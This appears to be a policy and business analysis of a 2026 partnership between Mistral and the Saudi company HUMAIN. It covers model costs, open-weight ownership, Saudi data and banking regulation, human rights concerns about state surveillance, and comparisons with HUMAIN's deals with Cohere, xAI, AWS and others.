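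The real cost would be higher, since chips often run less efficiently than this and developers make many trial runs, but even ten times as much would be €1 million. Staff cost far more than that. HUMAIN said in 2025 that more than 120 specialists had worked on ALLaM and HUMAIN Chat. At €150,000 each, a team of 120 would cost €18 million a year.

Developers need a large cluster for months to build a frontier model, for both the final training run and the experiments before it. The 13,800 chips that Mistral financed for its site near Paris give a sense of the scale.

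| Work | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Further training on a trillion Arabic tokens, with trial runs | €1 million |
| A team of 120 for two years | €36 million |
| 13,800 chips for three months | €80 million |
| 13,800 chips for a year | €320 million |

The smallest sum that fits the announcement, €200 million, would therefore pay for voice and cybersecurity models several times over. It could also pay for one attempt at a new large model on Mistral's scale, if the companies spent little on anything else. With €900 million, they could afford a serious attempt at such a model and a successor. Because adapting models costs so little, there is reason to suspect that much of the money is for something else, such as computing capacity.

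The companies could also keep their promise more cheaply by making the successor to Large 4, which Mistral has to train anyway, good at Arabic. They spoke of frontier models that "perform strongly in Arabic language", which need not be dedicated Arabic models. Mistral could include far more Arabic text in the training data, add Arabic tokens to the vocabulary and use HUMAIN's evaluators to test the result. HUMAIN would get a frontier model that is good at Arabic, and Mistral would get money and data for building it. This seems the most likely outcome, if the companies produce a frontier model together at all.

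### What open weights would give HUMAIN

The companies have not disclosed who owns the joint models. Even without ownership, HUMAIN could run the models, adapt them and offer them to Saudi customers if Mistral published the weights under a permissive licence.

But everyone else could do the same. G42, the Abu Dhabi company that also works with Mistral, could download an Arabic model that HUMAIN had helped to pay for and immediately sell services based on it. To gain an advantage over its neighbours, HUMAIN would need a contract that gives it exclusive rights or early access.

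Open weights would not let HUMAIN make the next version, because they don't come with the training data, the programs that prepared it or the engineers who know which experiments failed. HUMAIN could keep improving its copy, but if Mistral's next model were much better, HUMAIN would have to start again from that model.

The arrangement with MiniMax shows how limited "ownership" of a model can be. HUMAIN commissioned humain-m3 and put its own name on it, but plans to release the weights under the MiniMax Community License, so other users will be bound by MiniMax's terms. HUMAIN may have wider rights under a private contract, and it could seek the same from Mistral.

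Mistral and HUMAIN could also divide ownership of a model. The Saudi dialect version of ALLaM used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. With this method, Mistral could keep a general model while HUMAIN owned the added Saudi weights. But those weights work only with the model they were made for, so they would be worth little if HUMAIN lost the right to use Mistral's model.

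HUMAIN's position would be stronger if it kept control of the process for improving the models, including the recordings, the corrected answers and the tests written by native speakers. It already seems to want suppliers it can replace. Its HUMAIN Node platform offers models from several developers, which Middle East AI News (2026) says HUMAIN treats as "interchangeable layers". Mistral, however, would benefit from using the same recordings and tests in its own models, because it could then sell Saudi-quality Arabic throughout the region without HUMAIN. The rights to that material could therefore matter more to both companies than the rights to the first model they make from it.

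## Deployment in regulated industries, and who would be in control

The banks and telecommunications companies that hold those recordings are also among the customers Mistral and HUMAIN hope to win together. These companies must satisfy Saudi regulators before they share data with anyone, and Saudi law largely determines what "control" can mean after they share it.

### How a joint sale might work

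The companies did not say which "regulated industries" they would sell to. Elsewhere in the announcement, Mistral named five sectors where it thinks sovereign AI matters most: financial services, manufacturing, telecommunications, cybersecurity and the public sector. Manufacturing seems an odd choice, since few laws restrict where manufacturers keep their data, but the category would fit a customer such as Aramco.

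Saudi regulators have a practical reason to favour local hosting because they can inspect a data centre in Riyadh and penalise its operator, which would be difficult if the data centre were in Virginia.

Mistral and HUMAIN have not said how they would divide the work. Judging by what each has, HUMAIN would probably find the customer and provide the machines, while Mistral would provide the model and the engineers who adapt it. For example, a bank that wants help checking loan applications would assess HUMAIN's security and get the central bank's approval before signing. Mistral's engineers would then train a model further on old loan files, the bank's staff would test it, and HUMAIN would keep the machines running. The bank might sign one contract with HUMAIN for everything, which would be simpler but could leave the bank unable to hold Mistral directly to a promise of support.

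HUMAIN could also save Mistral some paperwork. The Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), which regulates cloud services, bars providers registered in its "Qualifying Category" from serving government or financial customers. HUMAIN's cloud already serves the Ministry of Commerce, so it has presumably moved beyond that category. Mistral would probably have to do the same if it sold a hosted service in its own name.

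However, Mistral would be relying on HUMAIN's salespeople to recommend Mistral's models, when HUMAIN has its own Arabic models to sell and would collect the hosting fee whichever model the bank chose.

HUMAIN's access to regulated sectors is better documented than any joint sale with Mistral. On 31 August 2026, a week after the Mistral announcement, HUMAIN signed a cooperation agreement with the Insurance Authority, which regulates Saudi insurers (Insurance Authority, 2026). Much of the agreement is about "exploring" HUMAIN's computing and products, but the two also agreed to work together on "secure access to insurance sector data". They did not say whose data this meant or whether HUMAIN itself would see it. The regulator's chief executive, Naji Al Tamimi, said the work would contribute to a data and AI strategy for the whole sector.

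Insurers have good reason to talk to HUMAIN because their regulator is working with it. The agreement also creates a potential conflict of interest, because the regulator would supervise insurers that buy from its partner. The announcement does not mention Mistral, although Tareq Amin spoke of bringing in HUMAIN's "partner network". At about the same time, HUMAIN signed a separate agreement with the communications ministry on AI infrastructure and possible investments, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Communications Ministry, HUMAIN Sign Agreement to Strengthen Kingdom’s AI Infrastructure* (2026).

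### Saudi rules on personal data

Saudi Arabia has no law specific to AI, so a deployment falls under its general data and cloud rules. The main privacy statute, the *Personal Data Protection Law* (English text from the investment ministry, MISA, 2025), covers all processing of personal data in the kingdom, as well as processing abroad of data about people who live there. Mistral's engineers in Paris would therefore have to follow it when handling Saudi residents' data. King & Spalding's *International personal data transfers under Saudi Arabia’s data protection law* notes that this scope is broader than that of the EU's privacy law, which reaches outside companies only if they sell to people in the EU or monitor them.

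A bank generally needs a customer's consent to process personal data or to use it for a new purpose, and training a model on old loan files may well count as a new purpose. The bank could instead rely on its "legitimate interest", but this exception does not cover sensitive data, which includes health records and biometric data that identifies a person. A bank that recognises callers by their voices would have to be especially careful with its recordings.

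Saudi law lets companies send personal data abroad for certain purposes, such as meeting an obligation to which the customer is a party. The transfer must not harm national security or the kingdom's vital interests, the destination must protect the data at least as well as Saudi law does, and the company may send only the minimum needed. SDAIA, the state data authority, has published standard contract clauses that companies can use as a safeguard, according to Baker McKenzie's *Saudi Arabia updates Data Transfer Regulations*.

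These conditions apply to disclosing data to someone abroad as well as to moving it. If an engineer in Paris opened a Saudi loan file to find out why the model had misread it, the bank would probably need to meet the conditions. Mistral could avoid this by sending engineers to Riyadh or by working on files with names and account numbers removed.

### Stricter rules for banks and the state

Banks also answer to the Saudi Central Bank (SAMA). Under SAMA's *3.4.3 Cloud Computing* (2017), a bank should obtain approval before it signs with a cloud provider, and in principle it should use only cloud services located in Saudi Arabia. It needs explicit approval to use services located elsewhere. The provider should not use the bank's data for secondary purposes, and the bank should have the right to audit the provider. If the contract ends, the provider has to return the data and irreversibly delete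 its copies.

In Mistral's definition of sovereign AI, the customer chooses the jurisdiction in which its model runs, but SAMA has largely made that choice for Saudi banks. The ban on secondary use also makes it harder for HUMAIN to build a joint voice model from call recordings it hosts for a bank. HUMAIN would need a separate agreement with the bank, and probably the callers' consent.

None of these cloud rules apply to a private cloud that the bank runs internally. The bank could run the same Mistral model in its own building without the cloud approval, though SAMA's *E. Related Regulations and "No Objections" Requirements* (2019) still requires that outsourcing any function not weaken depositors' protection. Running the model internally would give the bank more control, but it would also reduce what HUMAIN could sell to the bank.

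Other customers face different localization rules. Baker McKenzie's *Data localization and regulation of non-personal data* explains that cloud providers may not move public-sector data abroad, even temporarily for caching, unless Saudi law expressly allows it. Insurers must keep customers' personal data in the kingdom. A model that processed requests in France would be unsuitable for a ministry, even if it stored nothing there.

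The National Cybersecurity Authority's *Cloud Cybersecurity Controls* (2024) apply to government bodies, their companies and private owners or operators of critical national infrastructure, as well as to the cloud providers that serve them. A large bank probably counts as critical infrastructure, while a small one might not. Several of the controls affect who could reach the bank's system:

- The provider must get the customer's approval before it, or any of its own suppliers, accesses the customer's systems.
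- It must log what it does on those systems, and give the customer a secure way to export its data and virtual infrastructure.
- It must isolate services for government and critical infrastructure from those for other customers.
- It must fill the cybersecurity posts in its Saudi data centres with qualified Saudi nationals.

An earlier version also required providers to run these services from inside the kingdom. The authority deleted that requirement in 2024, but the deletion did not give providers permission to host abroad. The authority passed responsibility for data localization to an office within SDAIA, which organisations must consult before they act.

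The rules are likely to change further. By July 2026, regulators had issued a Responsible AI Policy, draft guidelines on AI cybersecurity and three draft consultations on the privacy law, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026). Any contract Mistral and HUMAIN sign with a bank would need a way to deal with new rules.

### What the state can obtain

The privacy law makes wide exceptions for the state. A bank may disclose personal data without consent to a public entity that needs it for security, for the public interest, to implement another law or to satisfy a court. "Public entity" covers ministries, public authorities and bodies affiliated with them. A public entity may also, on the same grounds, collect data from someone other than the person concerned and use it for a new purpose.

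The law also lists reasons to refuse disclosure, including danger to an individual's safety and harm to an accused person's right to a fair trial. These reasons apply to disclosures based on consent, public sources, anonymised use or legitimate interest, but not to those made under the exception for public entities. Under this article, a bank could therefore cite a customer's safety to refuse a request from a marketing company, but not one from a ministry.

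This exception permits disclosure, but the power to compel it comes from other laws, such as those on criminal procedure and counterterrorism. Customers could get some warning, because the rules on credit data must require a bank to notify a person when any entity requests their credit data. It is unclear whether a security agency could avoid this requirement.

### The proposed Global AI Hub Law

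In April 2025, Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let some data in the kingdom remain under foreign legal control. It is based on the "data embassy", a data centre in one country under the jurisdiction of another. Estonia set the precedent with a 2017 agreement to keep data in Luxembourg, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*.

The draft AI hub law was meant to attract foreign investment in data centres by letting other governments and technology companies handle data there under foreign legal frameworks, according to Out-Law's *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*. EnterpriseAM reports that the draft has three models for running such a hub and would give a guest country 120 days to retrieve its data if its agreement with the kingdom ended. The government had not enacted the law by spring 2026, going by CMS's *AI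 laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

The draft law would matter most if Mistral wanted to serve customers outside Saudi Arabia from HUMAIN's data centres. A German insurer, for example, might accept a Saudi site only if German law applied there. The draft would offer very little to a Saudi bank with Saudi customers, because the bank itself would still be subject to Saudi law.

### Testing the claim on one bank

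Saudi sovereignty "is no longer just about where data is stored", according to *IBM* (2026), Asharq Al-Awsat's report on an IBM roundtable. It also depends on who controls the models, machines and encryption keys when conditions change. A hypothetical bank shows what this would mean for Mistral and HUMAIN.

Suppose a bank has adapted an open-weight Mistral model to its loan files. It runs the model on 64 chips rented in a HUMAIN data centre in Riyadh, with eight chips for each copy, and keeps the encryption keys in its own building.

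On an ordinary day the bank is in charge. HUMAIN cannot read the files on its disks without the keys. But a model cannot work on encrypted text, so the machine has to decrypt a borrower's file before the model can answer a question about it. Someone with deep enough access to the machine could copy the file at that moment. Recent Nvidia chips offer "confidential computing", which locks the operator out of the memory in use. The bank should insist on it, although it gives weaker protection against someone who can physically tamper with the hardware.

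HUMAIN could also, in principle, replace the model with an altered one. The bank could detect this by comparing the running file's digital fingerprint with that of its own copy, provided HUMAIN could not fake the result.

| What happens | Who gains access to the data | Who could change the model | Who could stop the service | Do open weights help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington withdraws chip licences | Nobody | The bank | Nobody at once, but failed chips are hard to replace | Somewhat |
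| A Saudi authority demands records | The authority | The bank, possibly on the authority's orders | The authority, through the bank or HUMAIN | No |
| Mistral ends support | Nobody | The bank, if it has the engineers | Nobody, if the licence is permanent | A great deal |
| HUMAIN and the bank fall out | HUMAIN, if it gets around the bank's protections | The bank, and HUMAIN on its own machines | HUMAIN | Only if the bank has a copy and other chips |

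### If Washington withdraws chip licences

If chip exports ended, the bank would probably notice nothing on the first day, because the machines in Riyadh would keep running. The June 2026 directive, by contrast, stopped a hosted service immediately.

The damage would be gradual. If 5% of the chips failed each year and HUMAIN could not replace them, the bank would have about 52 left after four years, enough to run six copies of the model instead of eight. HUMAIN would also have to divide its remaining capacity among its customers and, because it is state-owned, might well put ministries and Aramco ahead of the bank.

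With open weights, the bank's engineers could shrink the model so that each copy needed fewer chips, or adapt it to run on hardware from another country. With a closed model, the bank would have to wait for the developer to make these changes. The bank would still need chips of some kind, though, and nearly all of HUMAIN's announced suppliers are American.

The US government could go further and stop American companies from repairing the machines or updating their software. The undisclosed terms of HUMAIN's existing licences might already give it some say over the machines in use.

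### If a Saudi authority demands records

The bank would almost certainly have to comply with a valid order, because it holds the keys, its managers live in Saudi Arabia, and it needs a licence from the state. Open weights, encryption and local hosting can keep out a foreign government or a supplier, but they don't restrain the Saudi government.

If the authority went to HUMAIN instead, HUMAIN could hand over only encrypted files, unless it also captured data while the model was using it. The cybersecurity controls require HUMAIN to get the bank's approval before accessing the bank's systems, but this requirement probably would not hold up against a security order, and the bank might never find out.

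The bank has some control over how many records there are to hand over. An AI system creates new ones, including every question an employee asks and a written transcript of every call. The bank could delete these after 30 days, but it needs them to improve the model, so it has a commercial reason to keep them.

Besides asking for records, an authority could tell the bank to make the model flag certain customers, such as those who send money to a particular charity. The bank can change the weights and instructions itself, so it could obey without asking Mistral, and Mistral might not know.

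### If Mistral ends support

Mistral might withdraw because the business was unprofitable, the French government told it to, or it had gone bankrupt. In each case, the bank's copy of the model would keep working, and nobody would gain new access to the bank's data.

Whether the bank could keep using the model depends on the licence as well as on having the file. Some open licences, such as Apache 2.0, are permanent and irrevocable. If the bank had a private commercial licence and Mistral ended it, the bank would still be technically able to run the model but might no longer have the right to. The same would apply to Mistral's closed products, even if they were installed on machines in Riyadh.

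The bank would still lose any new versions and the engineers who understood the model. It could probably keep using an ageing model for a few years to check loan applications. A cybersecurity model would go out of date much faster because attackers keep changing their methods. HUMAIN could take over support if it had learned enough by then, or the bank could adapt a different developer's model using the loan files and corrected answers it had kept.

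### If HUMAIN and the bank fall out

HUMAIN could stop the service by cutting off the machines. SAMA's rules would then entitle the bank to get its data back and have HUMAIN delete the rest. But these rules refer to "data", which may not include the adapted weights. The bank should name the weights in its contract, along with the corrected answers and the logs.

Moving the model itself is easy. A one-terabyte file, about the size of Mistral's largest model, would take less than 15 minutes to copy over a business connection of 10 gigabits per second. Finding 64 suitable chips inside Saudi Arabia and getting SAMA's approval for a new host would be much harder. A bank that started this work only when the dispute arose might be without its model for months.

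Amazon's cloud business, another possible host, was on track to open its first Saudi region in December 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). Moving there would free the bank from its dispute with HUMAIN but expose its data to American law. Amazon is also HUMAIN's partner in another Saudi data centre project, so it is not fully independent of HUMAIN.

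Open weights are valuable here because they let the bank leave HUMAIN. To do so, it would need an up-to-date copy of everything, stored outside HUMAIN's building, and preferably a small backup system that already works.

The PIF, which owns most of HUMAIN, also owns more than a third of Saudi National Bank, the country's largest bank. A falling-out between the two companies may be unlikely because they might settle a dispute quietly through their common shareholder. But that shared ownership is little evidence that the bank, as a customer, is independent of HUMAIN, its host.

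### The human rights objection

So far, the test covers only the bank's control. Critics of deals like this are more concerned about the bank's customers and anyone else whose data could end up in such a system. These people can have no control at all even when the bank meets all of Mistral's conditions.

The objection starts with ownership. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs both the PIF and HUMAIN. If the government wanted information from a HUMAIN data centre, it would be asking a company it controls. A private host might challenge an order in court or tell the public about it, but HUMAIN seems very unlikely to do either against its chairman's wishes.

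Saudi Arabia has also imprisoned people for what they wrote online. In 2022 an appeal court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, to 34 years in prison for her activity on Twitter, which included following and reposting dissidents. Courts later reduced the sentence, and she left prison in 2025. In 2023 another court sentenced Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher with very few followers, to death for posts on X and YouTube. An appeal court overturned the death sentence, and he then received 30 years. The Anti-Cyber Crime Law of 2007 makes it a crime to produce online material that harms public order or religious values. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) lists it among the kingdom's main data laws.

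The state also appears to have obtained private data covertly. In 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. American prosecutors accused a second employee, Ali Alzabarah, of looking up data on thousands of accounts for the Saudi government. He left for Saudi Arabia before they could arrest him. In 2018, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, concluded with high confidence that an operator linked to Saudi Arabia had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a dissident in Canada, with Pegasus spyware.

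AI could make this kind of surveillance much cheaper. A security service with a million recorded phone calls once needed thousands of people to listen to them. A language model could read all the transcripts for about €1,800, assuming 1,000 words per call and the token prices in the earlier insurance example. Producing the transcripts would be the obstacle, because speech recognition is still unreliable with dialect. A voice model that works well for callers from Riyadh and Jeddah would help with this, and voice is one of the first two things Mistral and HUMAIN plan to work on.

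This last point seems the most serious. It would apply even if HUMAIN never looked at a customer's file, because the state could use the joint models elsewhere.

Some of the usual outside checks are also weak. SDAIA makes the detailed rules under the privacy law, but it is a government body that developed ALLaM itself. If a public entity breaks that law, the main consequence it sets out is that the entity must discipline its own employees. A 2017 French law requires companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide to prevent serious human rights abuses linked to their business, but Mistral had about 1,000 employees in May.

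### How the companies and other defenders might reply

Mistral and HUMAIN did not discuss human rights in their announcement. They wrote about "operational sovereignty" and about organisations innovating "on their own terms", which addresses concerns about dependence on foreign platforms but not concerns about the Saudi state.

Defenders can reasonably argue that the deal would change little for bank records. Saudi authorities can already demand them, whichever model the bank uses and whoever owns the data centre. Hosting in the kingdom also protects Saudi residents from surveillance by other governments, and an American cloud would not necessarily protect them from their own government. The privacy law gives people some rights against a bank, including compensation for harm, and regulators can fine violators up to 5 million riyals ($1.3 million).

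They can also argue that Saudi Arabia would get the technology anyway, since it has a Chinese developer's Arabic model and anyone can download Mistral's older speech models. That is a fair point about general tools, but it is less convincing for a model of Saudi dialects, where the difficult part is the work on local speech that Mistral would help with. If Mistral offered only what Saudi Arabia could get elsewhere, HUMAIN would have no reason to pay for it.

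Larger technology companies have responded by pointing to their own internal checks. When human rights groups asked Google in 2021 to halt its plans for a Saudi cloud region, Google said it had commissioned an independent human rights assessment and addressed the issues it raised. Google did not say what the issues were or how it had addressed them, and it opened the region in 2023. Mistral and HUMAIN have not announced such an assessment.

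Mistral's general usage policy bans illegal uses of its services, among other things. But neither company has announced a limit on what the Saudi government could do with the joint models, such as a ban on using them for surveillance. A ban on illegal use would do little to limit the government, because the Saudi courts in the cases above were applying Saudi law.

Mistral is not completely independent of the Saudi state. According to DG Trésor, the French Treasury, an investment company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF), Sanabil, took part in Mistral's 2024 funding round. The round raised about $640 million from many investors, so Sanabil's stake is probably small and unlikely to give it much influence.

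Mistral could still write limits into a private licence for the joint models. It could forbid security agencies to use them and refuse to supply new versions if HUMAIN broke the terms. These limits would be difficult to enforce once HUMAIN had the weights, because Mistral could not see how HUMAIN was using its copy or switch it off.

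## How the deal compares with the companies' other partnerships

HUMAIN could also refuse such limits and turn to another supplier, because it has made similar deals with other developers. The closest match, a deal with Mistral's Canadian competitor Cohere, came less than seven weeks before the Mistral announcement.

### Cohere

On 9 July 2026, HUMAIN promised Cohere at least 50 megawatts of dedicated computing capacity, and the two companies agreed to develop Arabic and specialist models together. HUMAIN expects the capacity to be live by the last quarter of 2027, with possible expansion over five years, according to Middle East AI News. Cohere wants the capacity mainly to develop its next generation of models.

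HUMAIN and Cohere announced their deal in circumstances much like those of the Mistral announcement, during a visit to Saudi Arabia by Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister. Relations between the two countries had recently thawed after a rift of several years over the kingdom's human rights record, according to Semafor's *Saudi AI champion HUMAIN to supply compute to Canada startup Cohere* (2026). HUMAIN and Cohere also had a diplomatic deadline but still gave a capacity and a date, so a state visit can't fully explain why the Mistral text is so vague.

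The two deals differ most in computing. HUMAIN has promised Cohere 50 megawatts, and outsiders will be able to check at the start of 2028 whether Cohere has it. Mistral said only that it "will explore" using HUMAIN's data centres. HUMAIN and Cohere have not published a contract, so outsiders cannot tell what HUMAIN would owe if it delivered late.

The gap is narrower for models. Middle East AI News reported that Cohere and HUMAIN "will jointly develop" Arabic models, which is firmer than Mistral's "plan to develop". For specialist models, Mistral named cybersecurity and voice, while Cohere referred only to business and sector-specific uses. Neither deal came with a release date or a statement of who will own the results. Ownership could be especially awkward for Cohere, because both it and HUMAIN are contributing intellectual property.

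Mistral was also more open about money, in that it at least gave a figure. *Cohere lands compute and development deal with Saudi Arabia’s AI firm Humain* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that Cohere and HUMAIN did not disclose financial terms. At the rent estimated earlier, about €40 million per megawatt over five years, 50 megawatts would cost €2 billion. Cohere had raised only a little over $1.6 billion from investors in total, so HUMAIN may be charging much less, or Cohere may be counting on future revenue. Cohere could also be covering part of the rent with models and engineering work, and Mistral could do the same if it ever rented capacity.

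Asharq Al-Awsat's *Humain, Cohere Launch Strategic Partnership to Expand AI Infrastructure in Saudi Arabia* paraphrases Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, as welcoming the "infrastructure and flexibility" that HUMAIN would provide. This is in slight tension with his view that sovereignty starts with domestically controlled infrastructure. The two positions don't contradict each other outright, because a Canadian bank could still run a finished Cohere model in Canada, but another rift between Ottawa and Riyadh could delay the next model.

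### xAI

HUMAIN's agreement with Elon Musk's xAI is much larger and less definite. In Washington on 19 November 2025, the companies signed what HUMAIN (2025) called a "framework agreement" to build a network of data centres, including one of more than 500 megawatts, and deploy Grok throughout Saudi Arabia. HUMAIN would also build Grok into Humain One, its product for businesses, as part of a "unified national AI layer" for every public and private organisation.

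HUMAIN evidently didn't take that literally, because it later made agreements with Cohere, Mistral and MiniMax. A literal reading would have left Mistral with very little to sell to Saudi ministries and banks.

According to Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500-MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025), Musk said the first part of the planned 500-megawatt data centre would have 50 megawatts. This is the same as Cohere's minimum. xAI and HUMAIN do not appear to have announced that construction has begun.

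The one large transaction HUMAIN and xAI have completed is HUMAIN's $3 billion investment in xAI, made shortly before SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in February 2026. HUMAIN said that its xAI shares had become SpaceX shares. Bloomberg estimated the holding at 0.24% of the combined company, EnterpriseAM reported. That is too little to give HUMAIN any real influence over Grok, but it gives HUMAIN a modest reason to want xAI to do well. Even if the "hundreds of millions of Euros" in the Mistral deal means just under €1 billion, the xAI investment alone is nearly three times as large.

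### Cloud and sales partners

HUMAIN's work with the chipmaker AMD is the best evidence that it follows through on its deals. On 31 August 2026, AMD, HUMAIN and the networking company Cisco said that a system built with AMD's chips was running in Saudi Arabia and serving customers, according to Fierce Network's *HUMAIN taps AMD, Cisco and Together AI for Saudi Arabia AI infrastructure*. They plan to add up to 250 megawatts, coming online from the second half of 2027, and to reach as much as 1 gigawatt by 2030.

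The same day, AMD and HUMAIN launched "AI in a Box", a ready-made system for companies new to AI. It is aimed at oil and gas, financial services and manufacturing, according to Arab News' *Humain, AMD Launch ‘AI in a Box’ to expand enterprise AI access* (2026). Mistral also singled out two of these sectors in its announcement. Mistral could supply the models the box needs to run, so it wouldn't necessarily lose business to the product.

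Together AI, an American cloud company that specialises in open models, also announced a partnership with HUMAIN at LEAP, a Saudi technology conference held that week. The partnership includes a new 250-megawatt data centre in the kingdom. According to Techstrong.it, HUMAIN planned to deliver 7,000 chips by November and the full 120,000 in 2027. It is unclear whether the first batch arrived on time. The full order is more than three times the 35,000 chips that HUMAIN's reported 2025 export licence covered.

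The companies expect the Together AI partnership to produce more than $5 billion in annualised revenue in its first year. With 120,000 chips, that comes to about $4.75 per chip for every hour of the year, compared with roughly $3.10 in the earlier rent estimate. Together AI can charge more than a company that only rents out chips because it also sells finished services, but it would still have to keep nearly all the chips in use to reach that revenue.

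Together AI's chief executive, Vipul Ved Prakash, said companies want "ownership – of their models, their data, and their intelligence", a message similar to that of Mistral's announcement. But he attributed his company's move to Saudi Arabia to local opposition to data centres in the United States, according to Gizmodo's *Fleeing Data Center Backlash at Home, American AI Startup Sets Up Shop*, while Mistral cited customers' computing needs in the Gulf. Gizmodo also cites a warning from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, that building in a region at war could weaken America's technological lead and help China. If officials in Washington came to agree, Together AI's chips would be at risk.

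Amazon's AWS is one of HUMAIN's oldest partners. Their agreements have grown in stages:

- In May 2025, they announced a joint plan to invest more than $5 billion in infrastructure, AWS services and training.
- In November 2025, they planned a site in Riyadh with up to 150,000 AI chips, and AWS became HUMAIN's "preferred AI partner", according to Channel Post MEA's *AWS and HUMAIN Expand Partnership with NVIDIA AI Infrastructure*.
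- On 4 May 2026, HUMAIN (2026) announced that it would sell Humain One worldwide through AWS's online marketplace.

HUMAIN expected the last of these to benefit from AWS's new Saudi cloud region, which would support "sovereign generative AI deployments for regulated industries". Mistral and HUMAIN plan to sell almost the same thing. AWS is investing about $5.3 billion in the region, which is due to open in December 2026, according to ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026). But AWS announced the region in March 2024, more than a year before HUMAIN existed, so its opening would be weak evidence of whether HUMAIN keeps its own promises.

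Microsoft's agreement with HUMAIN came two days after Mistral's and is about as tentative. HUMAIN (2026) said on 26 August that the companies "intend" to offer ALLaM through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers, and to let customers use it in Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant. They will "explore" other work later, including infrastructure and joint sales. The firmest commitment is that engineers from both companies will work directly with customers. Microsoft also distributes Mistral's models, so it could offer a Saudi bank both Mistral's and HUMAIN's.

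HUMAIN has hired or partnered with consultants for similar work. Around May 2026, Accenture agreed to help Saudi ministries and companies put AI into daily use, including with compliance and cybersecurity, according to SceneNow's *HUMAIN & Accenture Partner to Scale Enterprise AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026), which doesn't give the deal's value. On 21 May, HUMAIN announced a deal with McKinsey for much the same purpose, according to TechIntelPro's *HUMAIN and McKinsey Partner to Scale Enterprise AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026). If Mistral's engineers adapt a model for a Saudi ministry, Accenture, McKinsey or Microsoft may already be working there.

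### Mistral's other deals

Mistral also has several partners in the region. On 22 May 2025, alongside the Choose France investment event, G42 (2025) announced a partnership with Mistral to develop AI platforms and infrastructure. Mistral would also explore research with MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi's AI university. The partnership covers Europe, the Middle East and the Global South, so it nominally includes Saudi Arabia. That September, Mistral signed an agreement with the Moroccan government to help build a national AI ecosystem, according to Middle East AI News.

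HUMAIN was Mistral's third Arab partner in fifteen months. The G42 deal resembles HUMAIN's most closely, since both paired Mistral with a Gulf company close to the state and had French diplomatic support. Unlike the G42 and Moroccan deals, the HUMAIN deal has a known value, though the figure is vague.

Middle East AI News also reported that Mistral was seeking money from MGX, an Abu Dhabi investor, for a $1 billion funding round. The talks were about an investment, not a partnership, and aren't evidence that MGX invested.

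Under Mistral's July 2026 deal with Microsoft, Microsoft will use Mistral's infrastructure in Europe, whereas in Saudi Arabia Mistral would use HUMAIN's. The Microsoft deal's "multibillion dollar" value also makes it more important to Mistral's finances than anything Mistral has announced with HUMAIN.

Mistral has given more detail when it was ready to build. *Europe's OpenAI Rival Mistral Bets $1.4 Billion On Swedish AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Sen, 2026) reports that Mistral named the site, the size of the investment and the chips for its Swedish data centre, and that its partner EcoDataCenter would design, build and operate the infrastructure.

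Mistral usually discloses less about its deals with industrial customers. In May 2026, ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus* noted that Mistral had given no detailed amounts for its agreements with those three companies. The main French contract with a public price was a framework agreement for Caisse des Dépôts and related organisations, worth up to €140 million over four years. It starts with 40,000 Mistral licences and could grow to 100,000 users.

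If the maximum price of €140 million goes with the maximum number of users, the contract costs €350 per user per year. Mistral won't receive all of that money, because two IT companies, Sopra Steria and Computacenter, hold the contract. At the same price per user, €200 million, the smallest sum that fits the HUMAIN announcement, would cover about 140,000 users for four years. That would be a large number of bank and government employees, and the partners have not named a customer. Compared with what Mistral has disclosed about its other deals, the HUMAIN deal is large, and its lack of detail is normal.

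### The deals side by side

| Deal | Date | Capacity | Models | Money disclosed | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAIN–Mistral | August 2026 | None; use of data centres to be explored | Cybersecurity, voice, Arabic | "Hundreds of millions of Euros" | Unclear; further contracts expected |
| HUMAIN–Cohere | July 2026 | At least 50 MW by late 2027 | Arabic, specialist | None | Unclear, but capacity promised |
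| HUMAIN–xAI | November 2025 | More than 500 MW | Grok | $3 billion investment in xAI | Framework agreement; investment completed |
| HUMAIN–Together AI | August 2026 | 250 MW | Open models | Only a revenue forecast | Unclear |
| HUMAIN–Nebius | October 2026 | Up to 50 MW from late 2027 | None | None | Preliminary |
| HUMAIN–AMD | 2025, expanded later | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | None | $10 billion | Joint venture; first system running |
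| HUMAIN–AWS | May 2025, expanded later | Up to 150,000 chips | None | Plan for over $5 billion | Mostly plans |
| HUMAIN–Microsoft | August 2026 | To be explored | ALLaM | None | Mostly intentions |
| Mistral–G42 | May 2025 | None known | Joint platforms | None known | Unclear |
| Mistral–Morocco | September 2025 | None known | None known | None known | Signed; terms unclear |
| Mistral–Microsoft | July 2026 | Undisclosed, in Europe | None | "Multibillion dollar" | Probably; terms undisclosed |

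### Protection or publicity?

HUMAIN may be working with several partners so that no single one can force terms on it. The June 2026 directive gave every foreign buyer a reason to do this, and backup models are fairly easy to keep available. If Mistral raised its prices, HUMAIN could move customers to Cohere's models or to its own.

But HUMAIN is less protected than its number of partners suggests. xAI, Together AI, AWS, Microsoft and AMD are all American, so one order from Washington could affect all five. HUMAIN doesn't seem to be trying to escape that dependence. Mohammed Soliman of McLarty Associates told Hancock that HUMAIN wants "to stay within the American AI ecosystem". Mistral, Cohere and MiniMax add more protection than another American partner would, at least for models, because they are not American companies.

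This explanation also applies only to suppliers. Together AI and Nebius are mainly HUMAIN's customers, and Cohere is both a supplier and a customer. A data centre company looks for many tenants because it has space to fill.

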